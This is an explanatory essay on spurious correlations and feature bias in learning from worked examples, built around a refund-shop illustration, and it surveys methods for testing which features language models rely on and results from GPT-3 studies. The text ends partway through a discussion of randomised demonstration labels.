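# Whether models learn which features of worked examples matter and which are incidental

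## What makes a feature of an example decisive?

People teach many tasks by showing finished cases. A trainee reads some requests with the answer each one got, then answers new ones alone. Users and engineers teach language models, the programs that produce text in systems such as ChatGPT, in much the same way, by showing them a few cases or training them on thousands. Each case has many properties, but only some are the reason for its answer. A learner that picks up the wrong property can reproduce every example perfectly and then fail on the first unusual request. The problem is older than machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) retells a laboratory anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle colour differences, until the experimenters realised that the rats were smelling the paint.

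Suppose a trainee is learning to decide on refunds from a shop clerk's past decisions alone. Every request the clerk approved was for a damaged item bought by card, and every request the clerk refused was for an undamaged item bought with cash.

| | Customer paid by card | Customer paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| **Item damaged** | Past cases: all approved | No past cases. Damage rule: approve. Card rule: refuse. |
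| **Item undamaged** | No past cases. Damage rule: refuse. Card rule: approve. | Past cases: all refused |

The rules "approve if the item is damaged" and "approve if the customer paid by card" both fit every example in the file. A customer who returns a cracked kettle bought with cash would get a refund under the damage rule but not under the card rule.

A *demonstration* is an input shown with its desired output, here one request and the clerk's decision. A *worked solution* is a demonstration that also shows the steps or reasons leading to the output, and the text that gives the reason ("approved because the screen was cracked") is a *rationale*. A *feature* is any property of an input that can vary from case to case: damage, method of payment, price, the length of the customer's letter. A feature is *decisive* if changing it alone can change the correct output, and *incidental* otherwise.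 If the shop's policy is to refund damaged goods, damage is decisive and method of payment is incidental. The association between cards and approvals is then a *spurious correlation*, which holds in the file but may not hold elsewhere. A trainee who decides by method of payment is using it as a *shortcut*.

Demonstrations are *underspecified* when two or more rules fit them equally well, and a *conflict case* is a new input on which those rules give different outputs. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) defines this formally for text, using two rules, h₁ and h₂, that each map an input x to a label y. In the demonstrations y = h₁(x) = h₂(x), and in the conflict cases h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). In one of the paper's set-ups, every positive text is a film review and every negative text is a restaurant review, so a model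 could be sorting by sentiment or by topic. A learner's *feature bias* is its tendency to follow one of two features that predict the output equally well.

*In-context learning* means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives a language model before it answers. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in earlier training that determine how the model turns text into predictions. The model therefore loses what it picked up from the examples when they are removed from the prompt. For example, a user might write out sixteen refund requests, each followed by "approve" or "refuse", and then add a seventeenth with no decision. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the more likely of the two words counts as its answer.

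*Fine-tuning* changes the weights. An engineer takes a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of text, and runs it on a chosen set of examples. The engineer measures how far its outputs are from the wanted ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process. The changes remain in the model afterwards. The same examples can have different effects when used in a prompt and when used for fine-tuning. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave pretrained models matched information either in a prompt or by fine-tuning, and found that learning from the prompt generalised more flexibly overall, with some exceptions. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages with exact grammars and found that fine-tuning worked better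 on new cases from the same language as the examples.

### The correct answer and the model's answer

Whether damage is decisive is a question about the shop. Whether a trainee or a model goes by damage is a question about the learner, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, keep them apart. They call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* to a property Z if

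$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

where X(z) is the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z. If someone changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review, an invariant sentiment classifier returns the same verdict. That is a condition on the model's answer. The expectation that the verdict *ought* to stay the same comes from somewhere else, namely from how the true label behaves under the same change.

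Counting how often a feature occurs with a label does not show whether changing the feature would change the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, demonstrates this with a toy grammar that generates restaurant reviews. At one setting, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. "Pizza" then predicts the label rather well, although swapping it for "sushi" in any given sentence leaves the sentiment unchanged. At another setting, negated phrases are as common as plain ones, so "delicious" appears equally often in good reviews ("was delicious") and bad ones ("wasn't delicious"). The word on its own then carries no information about the label, but replacing it with "disappointing" flips the label. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can give a meaningful definition of spuriousness without knowledge of the domain.

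The refund file supports his point. If the shop refunds only card payments because its till cannot return cash, then the card rule is correct and damage is the coincidence, but the file would look the same. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave it to the analyst of each application to judge whether a dependence is spurious. For example, a film's genre may or may not be a fair basis for predicting its rating.

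They also describe two ways in which a non-causal association gets into data. One is confounding, where both features have a common cause. For example, if online orders break in the post and online customers pay by card, damage and card payment will occur together. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the natural example of tides and light at night, which both follow the phase of the moon. The other is selection. A manager putting together the training file might drop the mixed cases because they look confusing, but those are the only cases from which the trainee could have learned which feature matters.

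### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

In language, a feature often matters only in combination with others. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers had been using "spurious" for two different kinds of feature. The first kind is irrelevant to the label, as punctuation at the end of a review is to whether the review is favourable. The second kind, such as the negation word "not", affects what a sentence means, but its effect depends on the words around it. Both kinds can correlate with labels in training data, and researchers had listed both as spurious.

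To separate them, Joshi and his co-authors borrow two quantities from the study of causation. Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, gave them counterfactual definitions with lawsuits and medicine in mind: would this patient have stayed healthy without the exposure, and would that healthy person have fallen ill with it? *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) applied them to the features that a network extracts from its input. For a feature Xᵢ with value xᵢ, a label y, and the rest of the input X₋ᵢ, the *probability of necessity* is

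$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \;\big|\; X_i = x_i,\; X_{-i} = x_{-i},\; Y = y\big)$$

and the *probability of sufficiency* is

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \;\big|\; X_i \neq x_i,\; X_{-i} = x_{-i},\; Y \neq y\big).$$

Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) is the label the example would have had if the feature had taken the value xᵢ. PN is the probability that changing the feature would remove the label from an example that has both. PS is the probability that adding the feature to an example that has neither would produce the label. Averaging over contexts gives a figure for the feature as a whole.

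Punctuation is the easy case. "The film is brilliant!!" is still a positive review if a full stop replaces the exclamation marks, so their probability of necessity (PN) is 0. Adding "!!" to "The film is dull" does not make that review positive, so their probability of sufficiency (PS) is also 0.

For negation, Joshi and colleagues use natural language inference, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In their example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Replacing "not" with "also" removes the contradiction, so the probability of necessity (PN) is high here. The probability of sufficiency (PS) varies with the context. Adding "not" to "The differential will grow" produces a contradiction, but adding it to "The bank is in Leeds" doesn't, because that sentence is unrelated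 to the first. Negation is therefore necessary in many contradictions but far from sufficient for one.

They also roughly measured PN. A language model replaced the feature in a random sample of 20 examples, and the authors judged the new labels themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap (the extent to which the second sentence reuses words from the first) and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks. With so few examples, the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 means little, but chance is unlikely to explain why both are so far above 0.

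Under the definitions given earlier, a negation word is decisive because changing it can change the correct output. A model errs when it treats the word as the *only* decisive feature and answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears. Joshi and colleagues still call the negation word "spurious" because they define spuriousness as 1 − PS, and they admit that this definition, read strictly, makes nearly every feature of language spurious.

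A third rule also fits the refund shop's file: approve only if the item is damaged *and* the customer paid by card. PN is then 1 for both damage and card payment, because an approved request fails if either one changes, but their PS can differ. Suppose that 90% of customers pay by card and, independently, 5% of items are damaged. If a request for an undamaged item was refused, damaging the item would get it approved with probability 0.9, whereas switching a refused cash request to a card would do so with probability 0.05. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) works through the same asymmetry for a fire that needs both a struck match and oxygen. People name the match as the cause, and it has by far the higher PS because oxygen is nearly always present.

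A model should therefore be invariant only to irrelevant features. Adding or removing the exclamation marks never changes the correct label, so a model that changes its answer has got at least one of the two versions wrong. But the correct label differs between "will grow" and "will not grow", so a model that is invariant to "not" gives both the same answer and must get one of them wrong.

Joshi and colleagues have some experimental support for this. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, and then repeatedly removed from its internal representation whatever a linear classifier could use to detect a given feature. Removing punctuation barely affected accuracy on the task. Removing most of the information about word overlap took around 300 rounds, and it lowered accuracy considerably on the hardest examples, in which the two sentences share many words but the second does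 not follow from the first. The researchers attribute this drop to the loss of combinations of word overlap and other features, which they say determine the label.

### Why examples alone may not settle the matter

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location. Shape would have fitted the training pictures just as well, and so would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, so nobody could have told from those pictures alone that the experimenters meant shape.

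D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general condition in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source that the engineers set aside for testing. Testing the trainee on more of the clerk's old decisions would not show which rule the trainee had learned, because both rules pass. They distinguish this from cases where relying on the wrong feature improves predictions on the data. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks reflected some of the doctors' own judgement, so any predictor that did as well as possible on that data had to use them. The refund file would have this fault if the clerk often forgot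 to note damage while the till always printed the method of payment. The card rule would then fit the records better than the other rule, whereas the two fit the file equally well as it stands.

Bayes' rule shows how stubborn the tie is. Write D for the damage rule and C for the card rule. After n demonstrations,

$$\frac{P(D \mid \text{file})}{P(C \mid \text{file})} = \frac{P(D)}{P(C)} \times \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_j \mid x_j, D)}{P(y_j \mid x_j, C)}.$$

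The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which the learner holds before seeing any demonstration. Each demonstration multiplies these odds by the ratio of its output's probabilities under the two rules. Suppose the clerk departs from the true rule at random in 10% of cases. If approval is correct under both rules and the clerk approves, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1. If the clerk refuses by mistake, it is 0.1/0.1 = 1. Demonstrations on which the rules agree therefore leave the odds unchanged, however many there are.

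A conflict case is different. If the item was damaged, the customer paid in cash and the clerk approved, the output has probability 0.9 under the damage rule and 0.1 under the card rule, and the odds move by a factor of 9. For a learner that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the card rule, when the damage rule is in fact correct, this gives:

| Conflict cases decided by damage | Odds, card rule to damage rule | Probability of the damage rule |
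|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 11 to 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 45% |
| 3 | 1 to 7.4 | 88% |

Three conflict cases are enough to overturn a very lopsided prior. With noisier labels, the learner needs more. If the clerk erred 30% of the time, each case would shift the odds by a factor of only 7/3, and the learner would need six. A conflict case that the clerk got wrong cancels one that the clerk got right, so these counts refer to the surplus of correctly labeled conflict cases over mislabeled ones.

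When the demonstrations contain no conflict cases, the choice between the rules depends on either a leaning the learner already had or information from outside the examples. Si and colleagues make the same point about in-context learning, which they say succeeds with few examples only if the model's leaning happens to suit the task or the user can impose one that does.

A language model's leaning comes from its earlier training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as "amortized" Bayesian inference, in which the model learns an inference procedure once, over a large population of tasks, and reuses it on each prompt without working through Bayes' rule. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) notes the drawback that training also fixes how much weight the prior gets against the evidence, which users can't directly control. Nobody can read a figure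 like "99 to 1" directly from a model, so the calculation above is best treated as a benchmark for what an ideal learner would do. Researchers can still estimate a model's feature biases from its answers to conflict cases.

Outside information can be a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to refund damaged goods. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) writes the odds between tasks as the demonstrations' ratio times a factor for everything else, including the instruction and the prior. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) calculate how many demonstrations such an instruction is worth. In their set-up, the task is to predict a number from five inputs, and a description of the task points to roughly the right formula. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, a precise description that is certain to concern the right task is worth about 106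 demonstrations. If there is a 10% chance that it belongs to some other task, its value drops to 4.7 before any demonstrations arrive. That value rises to 83.5 after 100 demonstrations, because by then the predictor has evidence on whether the description applies.

All the language models that Nguyen and colleagues tested made far too little use of a highly specific description when they answered straight away. Most came close to the Bayesian predictor only when they could reason in text before answering. It is unclear how well these results carry over from tidy numerical tasks to something like a refund policy in ordinary English.

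In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen had to name the sport that went with a country or the person who went with a company. Some prompts used ambiguous pairs as demonstrations, and others used pairs that identified the intended relation. On the same test questions, the identifying pairs gave higher accuracy throughout, and the gap generally widened as the number of demonstrations grew.

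## How can one test which feature a learner uses?

Both the damage rule and the card rule would pass any test made up of the clerk's old decisions. Tests on large datasets can have the same weakness, and it is harder to spot there. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) mentions a natural language inference dataset of sentence pairs in which the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the second sentence follows from the first. These words have little to do with inference, but the pattern holds in both the training and test sets, so a model that never answers "follows" when the word "cat" appears scores higher on both.

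A tester can measure how well an incidental feature predicts the answers by giving a simple classifier only that feature. *Style over Substance* (2026) did this for a benchmark of people's preferences between two descriptions of an emotion. On 563 pairs, a classifier that received only the lengths of the descriptions scored 79.7, and so did one that received only the names of the systems that wrote them. (The score is weighted rather than plain accuracy, so guessing would not necessarily earn 50.) A model that scores about 80 on these pairs may therefore be judging the emotions or just comparing lengths. The tester can find out which by using pairs where these two methods give different answers.

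### Conflict cases

Si and colleagues set out such a test for examples in a prompt, and the same steps work for fine-tuning. The tester chooses two features and writes demonstrations on which the two rules agree, with equal numbers of each label (they used eight of each). The tester then collects new inputs on which the rules disagree, and runs the model on each of them after the same demonstrations. The rest is counting. For a rule h, the *h-accuracy* is the share of conflict cases on which the model's answer matches the rule's:

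$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of conflict cases } x \text{ with } f(x) = h(x)}{\text{number of conflict cases}}$$

Here f(x) is the model's answer to the input x, and h(x) is the rule's answer. The name "accuracy" is slightly misleading, since h may well be the wrong rule.

For the refund shop, the tester could write 100 conflict cases, 50 for damaged items bought with cash and 50 for undamaged items bought by card. Suppose 80 of the model's decisions follow the method of payment. Its accuracy is then 0.8 on the card rule and 0.2 on the damage rule, because every decision that breaks one rule follows the other. With 100 independent cases, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so 0.8 is well above the 0.5 that an even split would give. This standard error accounts for chance in the choice of test cases but not in the choice of demonstrations, so Si and colleagues repeated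 each experiment with three random sets of demonstrations and averaged the results over 1,200 test cases.

The test needs both kinds of conflict case, as the scores of four imaginary learners show:

| Learner | Damaged, paid in cash (50) | Undamaged, paid by card (50) | Card-rule accuracy | Damage-rule accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by payment | Refuses all | Approves all | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Goes by damage | Approves all | Refuses all | 0.0 | 1.0 |
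| Refuses everything | Refuses all | Refuses all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Approves only damaged items bought by card | Refuses all | Refuses all | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model that refuses everything would match the card rule on every cash request and the damage rule on every card request, so a tester who tried only one kind of request could mistake it for a model that follows a rule. Models like this do occur in practice. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a study partly carried out by an automated research system from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, fine-tuned models on many pairs of features. When the two features were roughly equally strong, about 40% of the training runs produced a model that gave nearly every input the same label.

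Conflict cases can't distinguish the last two learners in the table, even though one of them has learned something about refunds. Adding a few ordinary cases to the test, such as a damaged item bought by card, would tell them apart. Reporting the two kinds of conflict case separately also helps, because a score of 0.8 can come from 40 matches in each kind or from 50 in one and 30 in the other. The uneven split suggests that the model leans towards one decision as well as one feature.

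Counting answers also throws away how close each decision was. A model that gives "refuse" a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one that gives it 0.99. Where the tester can see the probabilities, the alternative is to take the log-odds between the two rules' answers on each conflict case:

$$\ell(x) = \ln \frac{P(\text{card rule's answer} \mid x)}{P(\text{damage rule's answer} \mid x)}$$

The tester averages ℓ within each kind of conflict case and then averages the two results, as the feature-strength study does. A positive result means the model goes by payment. Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.95 on the cash requests and "approve" a probability of 0.6 on the card requests. The log-odds are ln 19 ≈ 2.94 and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, with a mean of about 1.67. A general leaning towards "refuse" raises the first number and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out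 in the mean. It can still distort h-accuracy, because a strong enough leaning makes every answer "refuse" and pulls the score to 0.5 whichever feature the model uses. However, a few extremely confident answers can dominate the average log-odds.

### What else could produce the score

A model might follow payment on 80 of 100 conflict cases only because it fails to recognise damage in a phrase like "there's a hairline running down the glass". Payment is then the only feature it can use, and the score measures an inability rather than a preference. To rule this out, a tester can first teach each feature alone, with one prompt in which every customer pays by card and only damage varies with the decision, and another in which every item is undamaged and only payment varies. A model that does well on new cases of both sorts can use either feature when the two conflict. Si and colleagues took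 a looser precaution by working with the larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, mainly because smaller models often did no better than chance on tasks such as natural language inference.

Models can also favour one output word regardless of the input. Si and colleagues corrected for this by calibrating the labels. A common method is to end the prompt with an empty request such as "N/A" and record the probability of each label, say 0.7 for "refuse" and 0.3 for "approve". If a real request then gives 0.6 for "refuse" and 0.4 for "approve", dividing by the empty-request probabilities gives 0.86 and 1.33, so the calibrated answer is "approve". Si and colleagues also shuffled the demonstrations, because models tend to repeat the last labels in the prompt.

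The label words themselves may carry information. "Approve" and "refuse" draw on what a model has already learned about refunds, which probably favours damage before the model has seen any examples. Si and colleagues used the labels "0" and "1" in their basic experiments, which have no such association with refunds. Keeping the real words probably makes sense for predicting how a model will behave in the shop, but not for testing what it learns from the examples alone.

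Features are harder to test separately when they tend to occur together. Customers with broken goods may write longer and angrier letters, so a model that seems to go by damage could be going by length or tone. The feature-strength study drew the passages for both classes from the same pool of topics and matched their lengths in the test cases. Length then predicted which feature the model used with a score of only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

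Another check is to reverse the pairing, so that the approved requests are for damaged items bought with cash and the refused ones are for undamaged items bought by card. A model that simply favors damage over payment method should use damage to decide under both pairings. The feature-strength study trained models on both pairings and found that they usually relied on the same feature, with some exceptions among related features.

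### Editing one feature at a time

Conflict cases suit a tester who controls the examples, or at least knows which rules are consistent with them. With a finished model, the tester can take an ordinary input, change one feature and compare the answers. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) did this with Tülu 3, a family of openly published models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all fine-tuned on the same examples. It scored a behaviour with and without a triggering feature in the request. One trigger was the phrase "Write a Python function", which made the models leave out their usual friendly opening before the code. Models of all three sizes responded to the triggers, the smallest most consistently.

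If the edited feature is incidental, any change in the model's answer is a mistake. Gardner and his co-authors instead asked researchers who knew each dataset well to alter test inputs just enough to change the *correct* answer. For instance, "I need to get a job at the earliest opportunity" became "I need to get a job at House of Pies". The phrase beginning with "at" gives a time in the first sentence and a place in the second. The edited versions of an input make up its *contrast set*, and a model counts as *consistent* on that set only if it gets the original and every edited version right.

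Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and ran good models of the time on them. A sentiment classifier's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original film reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones, and it got every review right in 77.8% of the sets. The program that had to attach phrases like "at House of Pies" had scored 95.7% on a standard test of English grammar, but it got every attachment right in only 17.3% of its sets. Random guessing would get both sentences in a pair right 25% of the time, so the program must usually have made the same attachment in both, whatever the phrase said.

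Edited inputs might be harder, so the researchers also tested themselves, each on questions someone else had written. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. On one reading task they dropped from 95.2% to 88.4%, while the model lost about 15 points, so difficulty may explain some of the model's loss there.

These models are now several generations old, but the method still applies and has the same limits. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure proves that the model has the wrong rule near that input, but a pass proves little, since nobody can write out every possible edit. A failure also doesn't identify the feature that the model used. A model that approves a refund for both a cracked and an intact kettle gives too little weight to damage, but it could be relying on payment or on the politeness of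 the letter.

Features that matter only in combination with others are also hard to test. Replacing "not" often *should* change the answer, so a tester who suspects that a model relies too heavily on "not" has to keep the word and change the rest of the sentence. That introduces new features, and Joshi and colleagues show how much these can distort the result. They tested RoBERTa-large for the shortcut "if the sentences share most of their words, the second follows from the first", using pairs that share many words but where the second does not follow. The model got 56.2% of these right in one test set and 93.6% in another. The harder set used constructions that are rare in the training data, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers". The lower figure therefore reflects both reliance on shared words and trouble with unfamiliar grammar, and neither figure is a reliable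 measure of how much the model uses the shortcut.

### Changing the examples

The tester can also corrupt the demonstrations and leave the test inputs unchanged. Suppose the tester shuffles the decisions among the sixteen refund requests in a prompt. If the model still gives the same answers to new requests, it cannot be getting its rule from how requests and decisions are paired, and may be using the examples only to recognise the kind of task. Si and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Sewon Min and co-authors that language models can largely ignore the relation between inputs and labels in a prompt.

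Shuffling the decisions breaks their link to both damage and payment, so it cannot show which of the two the model was using. Reversing every decision cannot show this either. Deleting every mention of payment from the demonstrations is a more specific test, because the damage rule still fits them but the card rule no longer has any support. If the model then stops following payment on the conflict cases, it had been getting the card rule from those mentions. The tester should also try deleting something harmless, such as the dates, in case the model is reacting to the gaps in the text.

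In real data, two features rarely go together every time. A tester can imitate this by building several training sets that pair damaged items with card payments and undamaged items with cash in, say, 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% of cases. The tester then trains a fresh copy of the model on each set. If errors on the mixed cases rise with the strength of the pairing, the correlation is probably the cause.

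When an incidental feature matches the label in most but not all test cases, a model that relies on it can still have high average accuracy. For example, a test set of 1,000 requests might contain 475 for damaged items bought by card, 475 for undamaged items bought with cash, and 25 for each of the mixed combinations. A model that decides purely by payment method gets 950 right, or 95%. Researchers therefore split the test set into groups by label and incidental feature and report the *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group, which is 0% for this model. The smallest groups usually matter most, but their accuracy estimates are the least reliable. If the true accuracy is 80%, the estimate from a group of 25 has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

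A low score in one group does not prove that the model uses a shortcut, because the groups can differ in difficulty. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on sentence pairs that shared most of their words, with the labels evenly balanced, so that word overlap could not predict the label. The model still did badly on pairs with few words in common, particularly those where the second sentence did follow from the first. Such pairs often require knowledge of the world. For example, to infer "He stays in a cold place" from "He lives in the northern part of Canada", a model has to know about Canadian weather. The training set with a 50% pairing is therefore a useful control, because any gap between groups that remains there cannot come from the correlation.

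The tester can also remove demonstrations one at a time, rather than altering them all, to see which one a particular answer depends on. The usual measure is the drop in the log-probability of that answer. If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9 with all sixteen demonstrations and 0.6 without the seventh, the seventh has a score of ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41. This takes one extra run per demonstration, so long prompts can require many runs. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of runs by removing random subsets of the text, recording how probable the original answer is each time, and fitting a linear model with one weight for each piece of text. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few pieces matter to any one statement. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

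Cohen-Wang and colleagues mainly scored sentences in articles, but their definition allows any piece of text, including a whole demonstration. They distinguish text that caused an answer from text that merely supports it. An old request that closely resembles the new one may look like the obvious precedent without having influenced the decision.

Removal works poorly when the demonstrations are interchangeable. If sixteen examples all fit both rules, removing one leaves fifteen that support the same answers, so every example scores near zero even though the model may depend heavily on the set. Removing about half at a time, as *ContextCite* does, helps only if the remaining half is too small to determine the answer. Each score also applies to a whole demonstration, which mentions both damage and payment, so it can't show which of the two the model used. The method is more useful when one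 demonstration differs from the others, such as a single cash request that the clerk approved because the item was damaged. If removing it moves the answers towards the card rule, the model had been treating it as evidence for the damage rule.

### Looking inside the network

A model's stated reason for a decision is another output and may not match what produced the decision, although asking for it would be quicker than these methods. Researchers can look at the network's internal state instead. The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a feature of the input from the numbers at some point inside the network. If a probe can predict the method of payment, that information is *decodable* at that point, but this doesn't show that the network *uses* it for the decision. To test that, the researcher has to interfere with the network.

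In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a 2018 Google language model that predicts words from their context. They repeatedly deleted directions from BERT's internal state, as Joshi and colleagues later did with RoBERTa-large, until no linear classifier could detect a given property of a word better than by guessing the most common value. Then they had BERT predict words from the reduced state.

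A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing detailed part-of-speech information, which a probe could also detect easily, cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. In these runs, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the researchers masked that word, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Across the six properties they studied, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing a property would lower BERT's accuracy.

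Removing anything from a network may damage it, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. In the part-of-speech test, this lowered accuracy to 56.5%, so the loss of part-of-speech information explains much of the original fall, but general damage explains a good part of it too. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, random removal lowered accuracy to 12.3%, compared with 7.1% for targeted removal. Elazar and colleagues count these relations among the properties that BERT uses, but it is hard to be confident when the difference is so small. In a second control, they restored the removed information as an explicit label and retrained the final layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

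The difference between a feature being decodable and being used also matters when checking whether retraining has stopped a model from relying on a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-large on data in which word overlap no longer predicted the label, and a probe detected overlap just as well as before (91.5%, against 90.5% for the ordinary model). They argue that this is expected when a feature matters in combination with others. A network that represents "not good" as a unit has to keep the "not" in some form, so a probe will find it even if the network no longer treats "not" on its own as predictive.

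*Patching* replaces information instead of deleting it, as amnesic probing does. The researcher runs the model on two requests that differ only in the method of payment, then copies part of the internal state from one run into the other. If the decision changes, the copied part contains something the model uses. If it doesn't, the model may still have used the method of payment earlier in the network. Elazar and colleagues tentatively explain their result on phrase boundaries in the same way.

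## Which features do models pick up from examples in a prompt?

Si and colleagues ran their conflict-case test on two versions of GPT-3. One, davinci, was a base model, trained only to continue text. The other, text-davinci-002, had also gone through *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to carry out requests. In each prompt, sixteen demonstrations paired the dataset's own label, such as sentiment, with a rival feature, such as length.

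The researchers tested davinci and text-davinci-002 on four tasks. On film and restaurant reviews, both models generally followed sentiment over the competing feature by a wide margin, whether that feature was topic, length, capital letters, the final punctuation mark or a word such as "food". On online comments, neither model clearly followed toxicity over the competing features, which included the race, religion or gender that a comment mentioned. The other two tasks, natural language inference and yes-or-no questions about a passage, used pairs of texts. On these, text-davinci-002 followed the dataset's label throughout, while davinci tended to follow the competing feature, which the paper describes as shallow.

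The figures for natural language inference are less uniform than that summary. They give the percentage of conflict cases on which each model followed the rival feature:

| Rival feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Genre: government or fiction | 87.9 | 28.7 |
| Genre: government or telephone | 89.1 | 39.5 |
| Words shared by the two sentences | 69.5 | 39.2 |
| Relative length of the sentences | 52.3 | 27.3 |
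| Negation in the second sentence | 41.9 | 34.7 |

The base model sorted texts mainly by genre, which is hardly a shallow property. It split about evenly between length and the dataset's label, and leaned slightly towards the label over negation. Its reliance on genre may also reflect trouble with inference rather than a preference. For text-davinci-002, Si and his co-authors suggest that instruction tuning may have included similar tasks. If so, its results may reflect that training.

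### Can the prompt change the preference?

The same experiments tested four ways of steering a model towards a chosen feature. The first replaced the labels "0" and "1" with descriptive words, such as "short" and "long". The second put an instruction at the top of the prompt. The third added a stock explanation to each demonstration ("The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1"). The fourth turned half of the demonstrations into conflict cases, labelled according to the chosen feature. The table gives the percentage of conflict cases on which the model followed the chosen feature, without steering and with each method.

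| | davinci, towards dataset's label | text-davinci-002, towards dataset's label | davinci, towards rival | text-davinci-002, towards rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Telling label words | 51.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Instruction | 41.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Explanations | 53.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Conflict cases | 52.4 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 51.6 |

(The columns for the dataset's label leave out the reviews, where both models already followed sentiment almost always.)

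Instructions had almost no effect on the base model. They worked much better on text-davinci-002, as its training would suggest. The gains in the last column are the largest, but the model started so low that it still followed the rival feature only 51.6% of the time with eight conflict cases in the prompt. An ideal learner starting at odds of 99 to 1 against the right rule, and expecting 30% of the labels to be wrong, would need only six conflict cases to favor it.

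These averages also combine results that varied widely by feature. In natural language inference, using label words that described the feature raised text-davinci-002's use of the government-or-fiction distinction from 28.7% to 95.5%. No method got it to follow shared words more than 51.9% of the time, and the label words "short" and "long" slightly reduced its use of length. On reviews, it continued to use sentiment even when instructions, or examples where sentiment and punctuation conflicted, indicated that it should use punctuation.

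A strong initial preference can't be the whole explanation, since an instruction reversed one of the strongest. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3 preferred sentiment to topic by 92.4% to 7.6%, but adding the instruction "Classify based on the topic" raised the figure for topic to 98.9%. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a task the model has already learned. Sorting texts by topic is such a task, but sorting them by their last punctuation mark probably isn't. The model may also have had difficulty detecting some features, such as whether one sentence reuses the words of another. The researchers reached no conclusion about how the preferences arise.

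### Do the labels in the examples matter at all?

If a prompt mainly helps a model to recognise a known task, then wrong labels in the demonstrations might do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, the largest being GPT-3. They scored each model in two ways, by how probable it made each label given the input and by how probable it made the input given each label, and so they speak of twelve models. For each of 26 datasets, they wrote prompts with sixteen demonstrations and then replaced the correct labels with random ones. (The two largest models got only six of the datasets, to save money.)

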